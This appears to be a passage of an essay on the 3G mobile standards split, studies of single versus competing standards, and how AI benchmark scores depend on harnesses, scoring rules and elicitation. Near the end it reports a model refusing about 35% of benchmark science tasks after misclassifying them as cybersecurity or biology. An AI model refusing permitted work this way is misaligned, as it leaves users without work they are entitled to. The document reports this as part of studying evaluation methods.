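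The ITU accepted several interfaces before the settlement, so the settlement was not a precondition. But the two sets of negotiations overlapped. Ericsson's Uddenfeldt remembers exchanging messages from a New York hotel with a colleague at the ITU meeting.

Qualcomm got much of what it had asked for on core networks. On the radio interface, it settled for something that could still be called one standard, without real convergence. The sale made this easier to accept. Qualcomm (1999) says the company would now concentrate on businesses such as phones and chips, and it could collect royalties on W-CDMA as well as cdma2000. Ericsson acquired a line of cdma2000 equipment to sell beside its own. Each firm could now earn money from both systems, which reduced the winner's extra gain in Farrell and Simcoe's game. As a result, neither had much reason to fight or to insist on merging the systems.

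### What the operators harmonised

Operators had meanwhile started their own talks. The Operators Harmonization Group, chaired by Li Mofang of China Telecom, met in Beijing, London, Tokyo and Toronto between January and May 1999 and grew to 35 operators and 12 manufacturers. It published its plan on 2 June in its *Open Letter to Standard Organizations* (1999).

The plan kept the same three modes. It changed W-CDMA's chip rate to 3.84 million chips per second and gave the TDD mode the same rate, but left cdma2000's unchanged. The operators wanted the radio hardware to be as similar as possible, so that one phone could handle several modes cheaply. They said they had taken the "greatest care" to protect every operator's existing investment, which largely explains why they did not insist on a single chip rate.

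The operators' main achievement was to separate the choice of radio from the choice of core network. The first version of each specification would include "hooks", places where engineers could later add a connection to the other side's core network. For W-CDMA, they wanted the hooks by December 1999 and the connection to American networks by February 2000. The cdma2000 deadlines were about three to four months later.

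Opinions of the group differ. The ITU's secretary-general welcomed its work as one more step towards worldwide roaming. In Ericsson's history, a participant calls it a "farce" that Qualcomm's allies invented to turn W-CDMA into cdma2000, and says that European operators took part to disrupt it. He was clearly on one side of the dispute, and the plan does contain real technical concessions, but he was right that the group did not produce a common radio interface. ITU's *Major progress in Beijing on standardization of IMT-2000* (1999) reports that the group also suggested that 3GPP and 3GPP2 consider merging by December 2000. They never merged.

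Task Group 8/1 approved the detailed specifications in Helsinki in November 1999, and an ITU assembly in Istanbul gave final approval in May 2000. The document ran to nearly 300 pages and cited many more written by the regional bodies. It contained five radio interfaces for ground-based networks.

| ITU name | Usual name | Main sponsors | Parent technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMT-DS | W-CDMA | ETSI and Japan's ARIB, with Ericsson, Nokia and DoCoMo | New radio design for GSM's core network |
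| IMT-MC | cdma2000 | TIA, with Qualcomm | IS-95 |
| IMT-TC | UTRA TDD and TD-SCDMA | ETSI and China | TD-CDMA from ETSI's vote, and a separate Chinese design |
| IMT-SC | UWC-136 | Universal Wireless Communications Consortium, an American industry group | IS-136, an American time-division system |
| IMT-FT | DECT | ETSI | European cordless phones |

Five is a slight undercount, because IMT-TC covered both the European TDD mode and TD-SCDMA, which engineers were still trying to align in June 1999. But some of the five differed less than others. UWC-136, for example, used 200 kHz channels for fast data, the same width as GSM's.

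### Failure or sensible accommodation

The ITU originally aimed to keep the number of radio interfaces to a minimum, and by that standard coordination failed. The two main interfaces were closely related, and Qualcomm's lobbyist William Bold claimed that it would not take much to make the European system compatible with cdma2000. If he was right, years of negotiation had left an avoidable incompatibility. But he was arguing for the outcome his company wanted, and his estimate didn't address which operators would have to pay.

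The ITU argued that allowing several interfaces would get 3G into service sooner, because operators could upgrade in steps, at different times, and keep their old networks running. It also expected multi-interface phones to solve the roaming problem, with a negligible effect on size, cost and power consumption by early in the new century. If this forecast held, customers would hardly notice the split, but their phones, rather than the operators' networks, would have to handle the incompatible interfaces.

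Cabral and Salant (2014), in *Evolving technologies and standards regulation*, make a more general case for separate standards. With a single standard, firms benefit from one another's improvements, so each has less reason to pay for research. Suppose an improvement costs 6 and adds 10 to the profits from a standard. A firm that shares those profits equally with a rival gets 5 and loses 1, while a firm with its own standard keeps all 10 and gains 4. Cabral and Salant conclude that two standards may be a "necessary evil", and that consumers are better off with them under certain conditions.

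Patents weaken this argument, because a firm can charge its rivals for using its improvements. Qualcomm charged such royalties, and would have done so under a single standard too. The theory also does little to explain how the split came about, since the negotiators were protecting networks, patents and market positions they already had. Judging by the talks, keeping two code-division systems was reasonable once both sides had invested so much, but it was not technically necessary.

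### Who broke ranks

The contrast between a Europe that favoured single standards and an America that favoured competition fits the second generation better than it fits 3G. Cabral and Salant start from a similar contrast for the second generation, when the European Union "mandated" one standard and the United States let several compete. "Mandated" is rather strong for GSM, but the contrast is broadly fair.

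Hillebrand's account suggests that the Europeans, not the Americans, abandoned the common standard for 3G. His European committee proposed several systems in February 1997, more than a year before Qualcomm refused to license its patents. When Qualcomm and the US Senate called for a single harmonised standard in 1998, the European side had already settled for a family of systems.

Neither version is complete. The talks of May 1995, in which the United States and Japan took part, had already recommended a path to 3G from every existing system. American firms were also divided. Keenan's *ITU OKs Multiple Standard Approach* names two North American groups, one for time-division operators and one for GSM operators, that kept pressing the ITU to accept several standards. Qualcomm wanted a single standard that its existing customers could move to easily. The parties were never united, because each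 wanted convergence on terms that protected its own network.

European operators did converge on W-CDMA. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks*, note that Europe adopted it for its 3G bands, while North America let operators choose. In 2000, after two years of American pressure, ETSI moved to adopt all the technologies the ITU had accepted. The European Union still required at least one network to use W-CDMA so that customers could roam, according to RCR Wireless' *ETSI to standardize all ITU-accepted 3G technologies* (2000). An operator that chose another technology risked being unable to connect with neighbouring networks, or having to pay more to do so. Few had reason to choose another, because W-CDMA fitted the GSM core networks that Europe's established operators already owned.

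## What single and competing standards delivered

At the end of 2002, two and a half years after the ITU approved five radio interfaces for 3G, cdma2000 had a large lead. It had 32.6 million subscribers, most of them in South Korea and Japan. The two Japanese operators that used W-CDMA had 153,200 between them, according to ITU's *Third-Generation (3G) Mobile*, and W-CDMA had hardly started in Europe. By the end of 2008 W-CDMA had overtaken cdma2000 and had 71% of all 3G subscribers, according to *Diffusion of innovation in mobile communications* (Bohlin, Gruber and Koutroumpis, 2009).

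### A slow start for W-CDMA

SK Telecom opened a cdma2000 network in South Korea in October 2000, a year before NTT DoCoMo opened the first W-CDMA network in Japan. The European Union had called for commercial 3G services by 1 January 2002, but few member states met the date. Sonera had a network ready in Finland that day but had no phones, so it could not sell the service until September. Hutchison opened networks in Britain and Italy in March 2003. GSM had also missed its launch date for lack of phones, so manufacturers had twice failed to deliver on time despite a deadline.

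The cost of upgrading explains much of cdma2000's lead. According to Cabral and Salant, an operator with a second-generation CDMA network had to replace some radio equipment at its base stations and update the software in its switches to move to cdma2000. W-CDMA generally required a new radio network. Outside Japan, cdma2000 operators could also keep using their existing bands without a new licence. By the end of 2002, 30 operators in 17 countries had launched cdma2000.

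European operators, by contrast, had to pay for new frequencies. By the end of 2002, governments worldwide had collected $106.5 billion for 119 3G licences, 94% of it in Europe. Germany's six licences cost $46.3 billion, or $7.7 billion each. These fees resulted from auctions held at the height of the market's enthusiasm and are a poor measure of the cost of W-CDMA itself, since Finland charged only an administrative fee for the same kind of licence. But the auction fees left operators with less money to build networks, and Bohlin and colleagues report that several firms postponed construction or handed their licences back.

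Japan had both 3G standards, which allows a comparison within one country. KDDI launched cdma2000 in April 2002 and had more than 5.3 million subscribers by the end of January 2003, while DoCoMo expected to miss its target of 320,000 W-CDMA subscribers. Gandal and colleagues warned at the time that Europe's commitment to W-CDMA might be a very costly mistake.

However, the early count of 3G subscribers made cdma2000 look more successful than it was. Most new phones on the upgraded networks used it, so a customer who replaced an old phone could be counted as a 3G subscriber. Korean operators themselves called the first version "2.5G". It carried 144 kilobits per second, the lowest of the ITU's minimum speeds, compared with 384 for W-CDMA.

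W-CDMA also had far more potential customers. At the end of 2002, GSM networks had 788 million subscribers and second-generation CDMA networks had 147 million. If the same proportion of each group had moved to its own family's 3G system, W-CDMA's share would have been 788 ÷ (788 + 147), or 84%. Its actual share was 71%, so cdma2000 seems to have kept some benefit from its cheaper upgrade and early start, although the two groups grew at different rates after 2002.

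Overall demand for 3G was disappointing. Bohlin and colleagues found that the spread of second-generation networks slowed 3G adoption. Calls and text messages already worked well, and the data services that were supposed to sell 3G took longer to develop than operators had expected.

### The interfaces that few operators used

The ITU's status report records launches of only two of the five interfaces by the end of 2002. The table shows what happened to all the main designs.

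| Design | What became of it |
|---|---|
| W-CDMA | Opened in Japan in 2001; the largest 3G system by 2008 |
| cdma2000 | Opened in South Korea in 2000; strongest in Asia and the Americas |
| TD-SCDMA | One operator's 3G system in China from 2009 |
| UWC-136 | Lost its main customers to GSM; its data technology, EDGE, survived as an upgrade for GSM |
| DECT | Remained a system for cordless phones |

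UWC-136 suffered because it lost the operators it was designed for, American companies with time-division networks. According to Tan's *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting* (2001), AT&T Wireless, one of the largest of these, was already building a GSM network on top of its old one because of GSM's advantages in the global market. ITU approval was not enough to sustain UWC-136 once the operators that had asked for it preferred another design.

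China waited until January 2009 to license 3G, then assigned a different system to each of its three operators: TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, W-CDMA to China Unicom and cdma2000 to China Telecom. By assigning the domestic design to its largest operator, the government gave TD-SCDMA a market it lacked abroad.

### Who paid for the split

Customers on cdma2000 and W-CDMA networks could call one another despite the split, because the operators had connected their networks. Building on this point, Gandal and colleagues argued in 2003 that a customer has little reason to care whether someone else's phone uses the same radio interface, as long as networks connect and each covers the places its customers visit. Compatibility matters when coverage differs, because a customer may then need to use another operator's network.

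Americans travelling to Europe could not use their CDMA phones there, but many GSM phones sold in Europe also worked in the United States. That compatibility was partly a benefit of American competition, since GSM was one of several systems with nearly nationwide coverage in the country.

In Cabral and Salant's view, operators and manufacturers bore most of the cost. CDMA equipment makers had a smaller market over which to spread development costs, and Qualcomm had to rewrite part of its software for W-CDMA. Customers would have paid some of this through higher prices, but none of these studies measured how much.

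Cabral and Salant also state that a GSM operator would have paid about the same to upgrade to either 3G system. If so, the cost of new radio equipment did not force Europe to choose W-CDMA. Their comparison probably leaves out the core network, though, where W-CDMA suited GSM operators better. Gandal and colleagues suggest that Europe instead chose W-CDMA because it gave everyone the same starting point, while cdma2000 would have given existing CDMA operators and suppliers an advantage in cost and time.

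Phones that worked with several systems were supposed to keep customers from noticing the split. In February 2008 Qualcomm (2008) announced a chip for data devices that would support both 3G families and both of their proposed successors, so one manufacturer could put all the rival systems into a single product. That made the split less of a problem, and also made it easier for Qualcomm to abandon the standards it had backed.

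### How the industry converged on LTE

Each family had a planned successor. 3GPP was writing Long Term Evolution (LTE), and 3GPP2 was writing Ultra Mobile Broadband (UMB), which Qualcomm promoted as the next step after cdma2000.

UMB lost to LTE even though it was scheduled to be finished first. In March 2007 Qualcomm (2007) expected 3GPP2 to finish the UMB standard within months and planned to supply sample chips in early 2008. The core LTE specifications were not due until the end of 2008.

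Verizon Wireless, one of the largest cdma2000 operators, chose LTE over Qualcomm's UMB. The trade site Fierce Network reported that Paul Jacobs, Qualcomm's chief executive, still hoped in January 2008 that UMB had a chance. Other operators then followed Verizon. In November, *Qualcomm Gives Up On UMB, Switches to LTE* (Zeman, 2008) listed Verizon, Alltel and AT&T among those that had chosen LTE, which left Qualcomm with practically no buyers for UMB. RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm ditches UMB for LTE* reported that even operators that had installed Qualcomm's latest cdma2000 upgrade had declined to commit to UMB.

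On 13 November 2008 Qualcomm stopped developing UMB and put its resources into LTE. The company was looking for savings as demand for phones slowed, according to a Reuters report quoted in the telecoms blog *Admitting the obvious* (2008). LTE still competed with WiMAX, as Engadget noted in *Qualcomm throws in the towel on UMB* (2008), but the split between the two 3G families was ending.

The operators buying the equipment made this decision. No vote merged 3GPP with 3GPP2, and no government ordered American operators to use LTE. Verizon and the others presumably wanted to join the larger market, with its wider choice of equipment and lower prices. Formal standards work helped them switch. Fierce Network reports that engineers added a way to hand connections over between cdma2000 and LTE, which removed a main reason for having UMB. An operator could build LTE in the cities first and let its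 customers fall back on cdma2000 elsewhere.

The change of generation also altered the incentives. In the earlier version of Farrell and Simcoe's game, an operator could earn 8 by upgrading its own system, or 10 − 5 = 5 by joining the other side and writing off equipment. LTE and UMB both used OFDMA, which divides a wide channel into many narrow frequencies and shares them among users, and either one would probably have required much new radio equipment. If an operator has to write off 5 either way, joining the larger market earns 2 more.

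The main losers of the 3G split all had a place in the LTE market. LTE had a mode for unpaired bands, so China Mobile, the largest user of TD-SCDMA, could join the common system without giving up the kind of spectrum it had. China Mobile later used that mode for its fourth-generation network. Qualcomm hoped to sell LTE chips to phone makers such as Nokia and Sony Ericsson.

### Did a single standard spread phones faster?

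Economists have tried to answer this by comparing countries. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, used data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that mobile phones spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. If y is the number of users and y* is the number of people who will eventually want a phone, the curve can be written as

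log(y/(y* − y)) = a + bt,

where t is time in years. A higher a means that a country is further along the curve, and a higher b means that it is moving along the curve faster.

Competing analogue systems reduced b by 0.06 to 0.07 in the more detailed versions of the study's model. Over five years, a reduction of 0.065 would make the ratio of users to future users 28% lower than it would otherwise be, since e^(−0.065 × 5) is 0.72. This substantial effect depends on the assumption that countries with a late start eventually catch up completely. When Gruber and Verboven allowed some initial differences to last, the estimate fell to practically zero. Only 13 of the 118 countries with analogue networks had competing systems, so a few unusual markets could also have influenced the result.

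The evidence on digital systems was weaker still. Competing systems again seemed to slow growth, but only eight countries had them. One typical estimate of the effect was −0.091, with a standard error of 0.148. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −0.38 to +0.20, which includes both serious harm and a clear benefit.

*Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2001) compared 25 developed countries from 1994 to 1999. It found that countries with more than one digital standard did not have fewer subscribers than expected, given price, population, income, the presence of analogue subscribers and several other factors. The estimated effect of multiple standards was positive and borderline statistically significant, so competing standards may even have increased subscriber numbers.

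This regression appears only in a preliminary draft marked incomplete. The article published in 2003 contains no regression and leaves the effect on adoption to future research, but it keeps the argument that good coverage and connections between networks can replace a common standard. The regression also compares countries at the same price, so if competing standards increased adoption by making phones cheaper, the estimate would miss that benefit.

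Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, separately examined when digital service began, how quickly subscribers joined and how much calls cost. Their data covered 32 industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000, although missing figures limited the main estimates to 25. Countries with a single standard started earlier and gained subscribers faster, but their prices were higher. Koski and Kretschmer's explanation is that firms with incompatible systems cut prices to win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

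A single standard had a statistically significant effect on the speed of adoption only after a correction for launch dates. Countries that expected a profitable market tended to launch early, so the countries with subscribers in any given year were not a random selection. Koski and Kretschmer obtained part of their data from Salant and Waverman, so differences in method probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' conclusions.

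The estimates are hard to believe. They imply that a single standard raised the logarithm of the price by 12.5, which would mean prices more than 200,000 times as high. The likely reason is that the model includes a fixed effect for each country, and a country's policy on standards hardly changed during the period. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the policy from everything else that made the country different.

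Even taken at face value, the figures leave the overall benefit in doubt. The direct effect of a single standard on diffusion was +11.8, but higher prices reduced diffusion by 10.5 (0.84 × 12.5). The net effect of 1.3 is much smaller than the standard error of the first figure alone, which is 5.1. Nokia, which had a large interest in GSM, helped to fund the study, but the finding on prices hardly favours Nokia's interests.

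Later work does not settle the dispute. A draft paper by Bohlin and colleagues found that second-generation markets grew faster when they were more concentrated in one technology. It measured concentration by adding the squares of the technologies' market shares. A market with one technology scores 1, and a market split equally between two scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This index counts a market as standardised even if its operators chose the same system freely, so it cannot show that a mandate was necessary. Harald Gruber worked on both this study and the one from 2001, and the later model adapts the earlier one.

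Lee and Brown (2013), in *Adoption Factors of Ubiquitous Broadband*, reached a different result for broadband in 2004 and 2005. They combined fixed and mobile connections and compared countries with one mobile broadband standard to countries with several. In the 73 observations from developed countries, having several standards was associated with more broadband. Lee and Brown infer from its higher statistical significance that a single standard was more effective in developing countries, but the estimated effect there was slightly larger for several standards (0.39) than for one (0.33). Causation could also run the other way, because a rich and growing market attracts more technologies.

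### What else differed between the countries

Launch dates are the most obvious difficulty. Every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator by March 1995, when the United States finished its first large auction of frequencies for digital phones. If the ratio of users to future users grows by half each year everywhere, a country that starts three years late will have a ratio 1.5³, or about 3.4, times lower on any given date, even if its choice of standard makes no difference. Gandal and colleagues explain Europe's early lead by its earlier start.

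It would be wrong to remove the whole effect of launch dates, however, because a common standard may itself help a country to start earlier. Koski and Kretschmer estimated that a common standard multiplied the chance of a launch in any given year by between 4 and 27, depending on the version of the model. This estimate may partly reflect the fact that most countries with a single standard were in Europe, where GSM equipment was available first.

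Competition between operators is easy to confuse with competition between standards, but they are different. Two operators can compete using GSM, as they did in most of Europe, and a monopoly can run two incompatible systems. Gruber and Verboven found that competition between digital operators raised b by 0.12 to 0.18 in their main versions, with standard errors of about 0.04. These estimates are much more precise than those for competing digital standards. Bohlin and colleagues also consider competition between firms the main influence on adoption speed in every generation. A country that adopted GSM and licensed a second operator may have owed more of its growth to the second licence than to GSM.

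Countries also differed in who paid for a call. In the United States, Canada and, until 1999, Mexico, mobile customers paid to receive calls as well as to make them. This gave people a reason to keep their phones switched off or not to buy one. The same three countries let operators choose their digital standards. Koski and Kretschmer found signs that the payment rule slowed adoption, but they could not separate its effect statistically from other features of the three countries. Anyone who simply compares Europe with North America would therefore wrongly attribute some of this effect to competing standards.

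Together, the studies moderately support the view that a single standard helped a new service spread. They don't support a precise figure for how much it helped, and they give little reason to think competing standards did great harm in rich countries.

### How sharing can weaken research

Cabral and Salant's case for separate standards rests on a model of two firms that both have the current technology and are trying to develop the next one. In each period, the firms decide whether to adopt a common standard and then choose how much to spend on research. If they share a standard, both benefit as soon as either succeeds. If they have separate standards, the successful firm moves ahead, and the two then negotiate a common standard around the better technology.

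Each firm chooses its probability of success, ρ, and pays ρ²/2 for it, so each increase in ρ costs more than the last. In this example, the discount factor is 0.9, so a gain of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and each firm gains 0.8 when both move to the new technology under a shared standard.

With a shared standard, a firm's own success matters only if its rival fails. The probability of that is 1 − ρ, so a little more effort brings a benefit of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − ρ) at a cost of ρ. The firm increases its effort until the two are equal:

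ρ = 0.72(1 − ρ), which gives ρ = 0.72/1.72 ≈ 0.42.

Now suppose the firms keep separate standards for one more period. If only one succeeds, it can negotiate from a stronger position, and it ends up with 0.2 more than it would have had under a shared standard. The other gets 0.2 less. Success is now worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 if the rival fails. It is still worth 0.2 if the rival succeeds, because it saves the firm from negotiating as the weaker side. The balance becomes

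ρ = 0.9[(1 − ρ) × 1 + ρ × 0.2], which gives ρ = 0.9/1.72 ≈ 0.52.

The chance that at least one firm succeeds is 1 − 0.58² = 0.66 with a shared standard and 1 − 0.48² = 0.77 with separate ones. Rivalry raises each firm's own chance of success from 0.42 to 0.52, closer to the level that would be best for them jointly, which is about 0.59 in this example. When the firms share a standard, each aims too low because it ignores what its success is worth to the other.

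The advantage is small, however, leaving each firm only about 0.03 better off after it pays for the additional research. If incompatible equipment costs each firm more than that during the period, they should agree on a standard at once. Cabral and Salant therefore assume that the short-term loss from having two standards is small.

They also assume that the leader does not earn much more than the firm behind it. If the advantage in the example were 0.8 instead of 0.2, each firm would aim for a probability of 0.84. Both would then spend so much trying to get ahead that they would be worse off than with a shared standard.

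The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that an agreement on a standard is permanent and that every later improvement to it is free to both firms. In mobile phones, patent royalties meant that improvements were not entirely free. Cabral and Salant acknowledge that reality lies somewhere between complete sharing and none. The more a firm can earn from licences or from being first to sell a new feature, the less a common standard weakens its research.

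The model also predicts that firms will merge their standards as soon as one gets ahead. cdma2000 reached the market a year before W-CDMA, yet the European side did not adopt it, and the two systems remained separate after both had succeeded. The prediction probably failed because the model has no installed base. Its firms can change standards without replacing equipment, while real operators had to wait until a new generation made most of them replace their radio equipment anyway.

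Whether separate standards or a single one is better for consumers depends on who bears the cost of incompatibility. Cabral and Salant show that if firms absorb most of that cost and prefer separate standards, then separate standards are also best for society. If the cost mainly raises prices, a mandated standard may leave consumers better off.

### When to settle on a standard

The American experience is a reason to be careful about choosing a standard too early. In 1989 the American mobile industry's association voted for a time-division system, mainly because it was ready for commercial use, while Qualcomm's code-division system still looked far from ready. If the government had made the vote binding, Qualcomm might have had no home market in which to prove its technology. Instead, American engineers published a standard for it in July 1993, and both main 3G systems used code division.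 Gruber and Verboven accept that this may have been an important benefit of competition. But Europe might have arrived at code division anyway, since the wideband design that lost to GSM had already included a form of it.

Tan reports that in the United States, uncertainty about which of the three standards would win delayed network construction and led some operators to switch systems.

High-definition television is a clearer example of an early mistake. Japan and Europe committed to standards very early, and Japan's government promoted an analogue system even though the world was moving to digital. The United States let designs compete before deciding centrally. Gandal and colleagues say it is generally agreed that this produced a better prototype.

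*Choosing Standards*, a study of first-generation phone networks, argues that society can also lose a great deal when regulators are slow to choose or implement a standard. Bohlin and colleagues cite an estimate that the late start of first-generation service cost American consumers $25 billion to $50 billion a year. Tan attributes the delay to frequency allocation, regulation and industry politics. Competing standards cannot explain it, because the United States had only one analogue standard.

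GSM avoided most of the risk of choosing early, because the committee had seen prototypes tested, few European customers had equipment to give up, and the standard left room for improvement. An early standard seems best under these conditions, because it brings the benefits of a large market while there is little to write off.

Europe committed to W-CDMA with less practical evidence and a much larger installed base. Its operators spent years waiting for phones while cdma2000 grew, though their customers could keep using GSM. The choice succeeded commercially, largely because GSM operators had so many customers to bring with them. A smaller group of countries that made the same commitment might have been left with an isolated system.

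The record offers little support for forcing two established systems together. The attempt to do so in 1998 and 1999 led to years of argument and produced only a common name. Competition followed by convergence worked better, but it took almost eleven years from ETSI's vote on W-CDMA to the end of UMB. It also depended on connections between the rival networks, a new generation of equipment and one side being much larger than the other. If the two families had been the same size, Verizon would have had far less reason to change sides.

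## What a shared AI evaluation standard would have to fix

A GSM phone had to follow the standard to connect, but nothing similar forces people who test AI models to use the same settings. A shared standard would therefore have to name each of the dozen or so settings that can change a score.

In November 2026, one setting, the harness, was enough to reverse the order of two leading models on a test called ARC-AGI-3. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which was presumably achieved with a harness adapted to Anthropic's models.

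| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable leads by 9 points in one column, and Astra leads by 2 in the other. An advertisement could also mix the columns using only correct numbers, by setting Astra's 100% beside Fable's 79%, or Fable's 97.7% beside Astra's 70.3%.

### Two harnesses for one test

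ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. At each step it receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

The standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them into later moves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

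ARC Prize began publishing both scores in September 2026, after a dispute with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history greatly improved its results. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

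Both sides had a point. Customers can use the features that OpenAI switched on, so a test without them understates what the model can do in practice. But if every developer supplies its own harness, the test compares combinations of model and harness rather than models alone. A uniform harness may not be neutral either. The Decoder reports that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked the relevant features. If it had, using the same harness for every model would still have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

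Publishing both scores under separate labels seems the best answer. A shared standard could require this and allow comparisons only within a column.

### The rest of the protocol

A standard that fixed the harness would also have to settle what the test measures. OpenAI declared the age of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize declined to draw that conclusion, because its games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended.

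A shared standard would also have to specify the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model plays as well as whether it wins. A model gets full marks for a level if it needs no more actions than the median human who completed it. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that the rule penalises slower play quadratically. A model that wins a level in 20 actions when the human needed 10 would get (10/20)² = 25%, while a tester who counted only wins would record 100%. The rule also gives the hardest levels more weight.

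A standard would also have to specify the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, but its median for each level excludes everyone who failed to complete that level. momom2, a critic, roughly estimates from published graphs that the average person would score between 40 and 80%. If that is anywhere near right, Astra's 70.3% could count as well below human level or as about average, depending on the baseline. The standard would need to define "solvable by humans" too. For the earlier test ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it, so a task that eight out of ten people failed would still count as solvable.

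Scores also depend on which tasks the tester uses. ARC Prize publishes some games and withholds others. Zeng and colleagues cite scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so it would expect lower scores on them. Sol might have benefited from seeing public games in training, but with scores this low, luck on a few games could also explain the difference.

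A model's name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested, because companies that host the model may compress it or limit how much text it can read at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to record the model's host, version and settings.

Safeguards can switch a test to a different model partway through. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. It classified science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and the older Opus 4.8 took over. The evaluators published one comparison for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and another that included those Opus 4.8 took over.

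Suppose a model refuses 35% of all tasks and solves 80% of the rest. Its score is 80% if the tester excludes refusals and 52% (0.65 × 80%) if refusals count as failures. If a weaker model takes over the refused tasks and solves half of them, the combined score is 52% + 17.5% = 69.5%. A customer would want to know the combined score, but measuring how dangerous the model would be if stolen requires a test with the safeguards off.

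Elicitation can make a large difference to scores. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with no reasoning, so more effort did not always help. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Testers do not always have time to try every setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only one on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also reworded its default prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward, as its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows.

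A limit on computing can stop a model before it finishes. ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a run, but its twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791, so strict enforcement would have cut all of them short. The standard run with the most reasoning was the cheapest and the one with none was the most expensive, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. A limit in dollars also buys more computing whenever a developer lowers its prices. A shared standard would do better to limit the amount of text a model may generate or the number of moves it may make, and to report the cost separately.

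A shared standard would also have to set the number of attempts. ARC Prize uses a single run. Zeng and colleagues wrote a harness that makes the model express each game's rules as a program and test them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with it. They used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results can only raise a score, though most of the improvement over 13.3% must come from the harness, since rerunning alone could hardly account for gains on so many games.

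A single run also gives little information about the margin of error. ARC Prize's semi-private set had 55 games in the spring. If the November scores came from 55 independent games, each either won or lost, Astra's 70.3% would have a standard error of √(0.703 × 0.297/55), or 6.2 points, and Fable's 79% would have one of 5.5 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, nearly as large as the 8.7-point gap between the two scores.

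The real error is probably smaller, because the games give partial marks and both models played the same ones. Still, Fable's lead with the standard harness is weak evidence that it would also win on a new set of games. In AI 800-3, a publication on evaluation, NIST uses a statistical model that can separate differences between questions from differences between AI systems. When NIST tried this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods in many cases.

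### What the guidance says about comparing models

The International Network's July 2026 guidance addresses this problem. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft of voluntary practices from January, and adopts three of its principles: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be reasonable.

The International Network says that for results to be comparable, testers should always mark answers with the same criteria and the same graders, but how they obtain the answers may vary with the purpose. They should hold the prompt and settings constant to find out whether one prompt works better for one model than for another, but they may need to adapt the prompt to find out what each model can do, because a model that does badly with an unsuitable prompt might do well with a better one.

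This is a sensible division, and it fits ARC-AGI-3, where both harnesses use the same scoring rule. But it doesn't settle how to rank the models. A tester who reports 70.3% for Astra and another who reports 100% could both be following the guidance if they state their purpose and document their settings. The two documents also use different terms, with NIST using "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls elicitation.

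A stricter standard could equalise the effort spent on each model instead of the settings. For example, each model might get the same number of trial runs and engineer hours, with a written record of every change. This would prevent a tester from spending a month on one model and an afternoon on another. Developers would still have an advantage, because their engineers know their own model best. An outside tester might never have found the two settings that OpenAI used.

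### The tests that matter most for severe harm

The Network's guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, most tests of agents (models that use tools and work through many steps), studies of how much a model helps people, and experts' assessments of professional skill. These omissions matter because severe harm seldom depends on one correct answer. NIST AI 800-2 covers agents in more depth.

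A cyberattack takes many steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 20 steps and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the attack about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A difference of four percentage points on single questions becomes a difference of 46 points on the whole task. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, and single questions do not measure that ability either. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the researchers' findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to NIST's draft.

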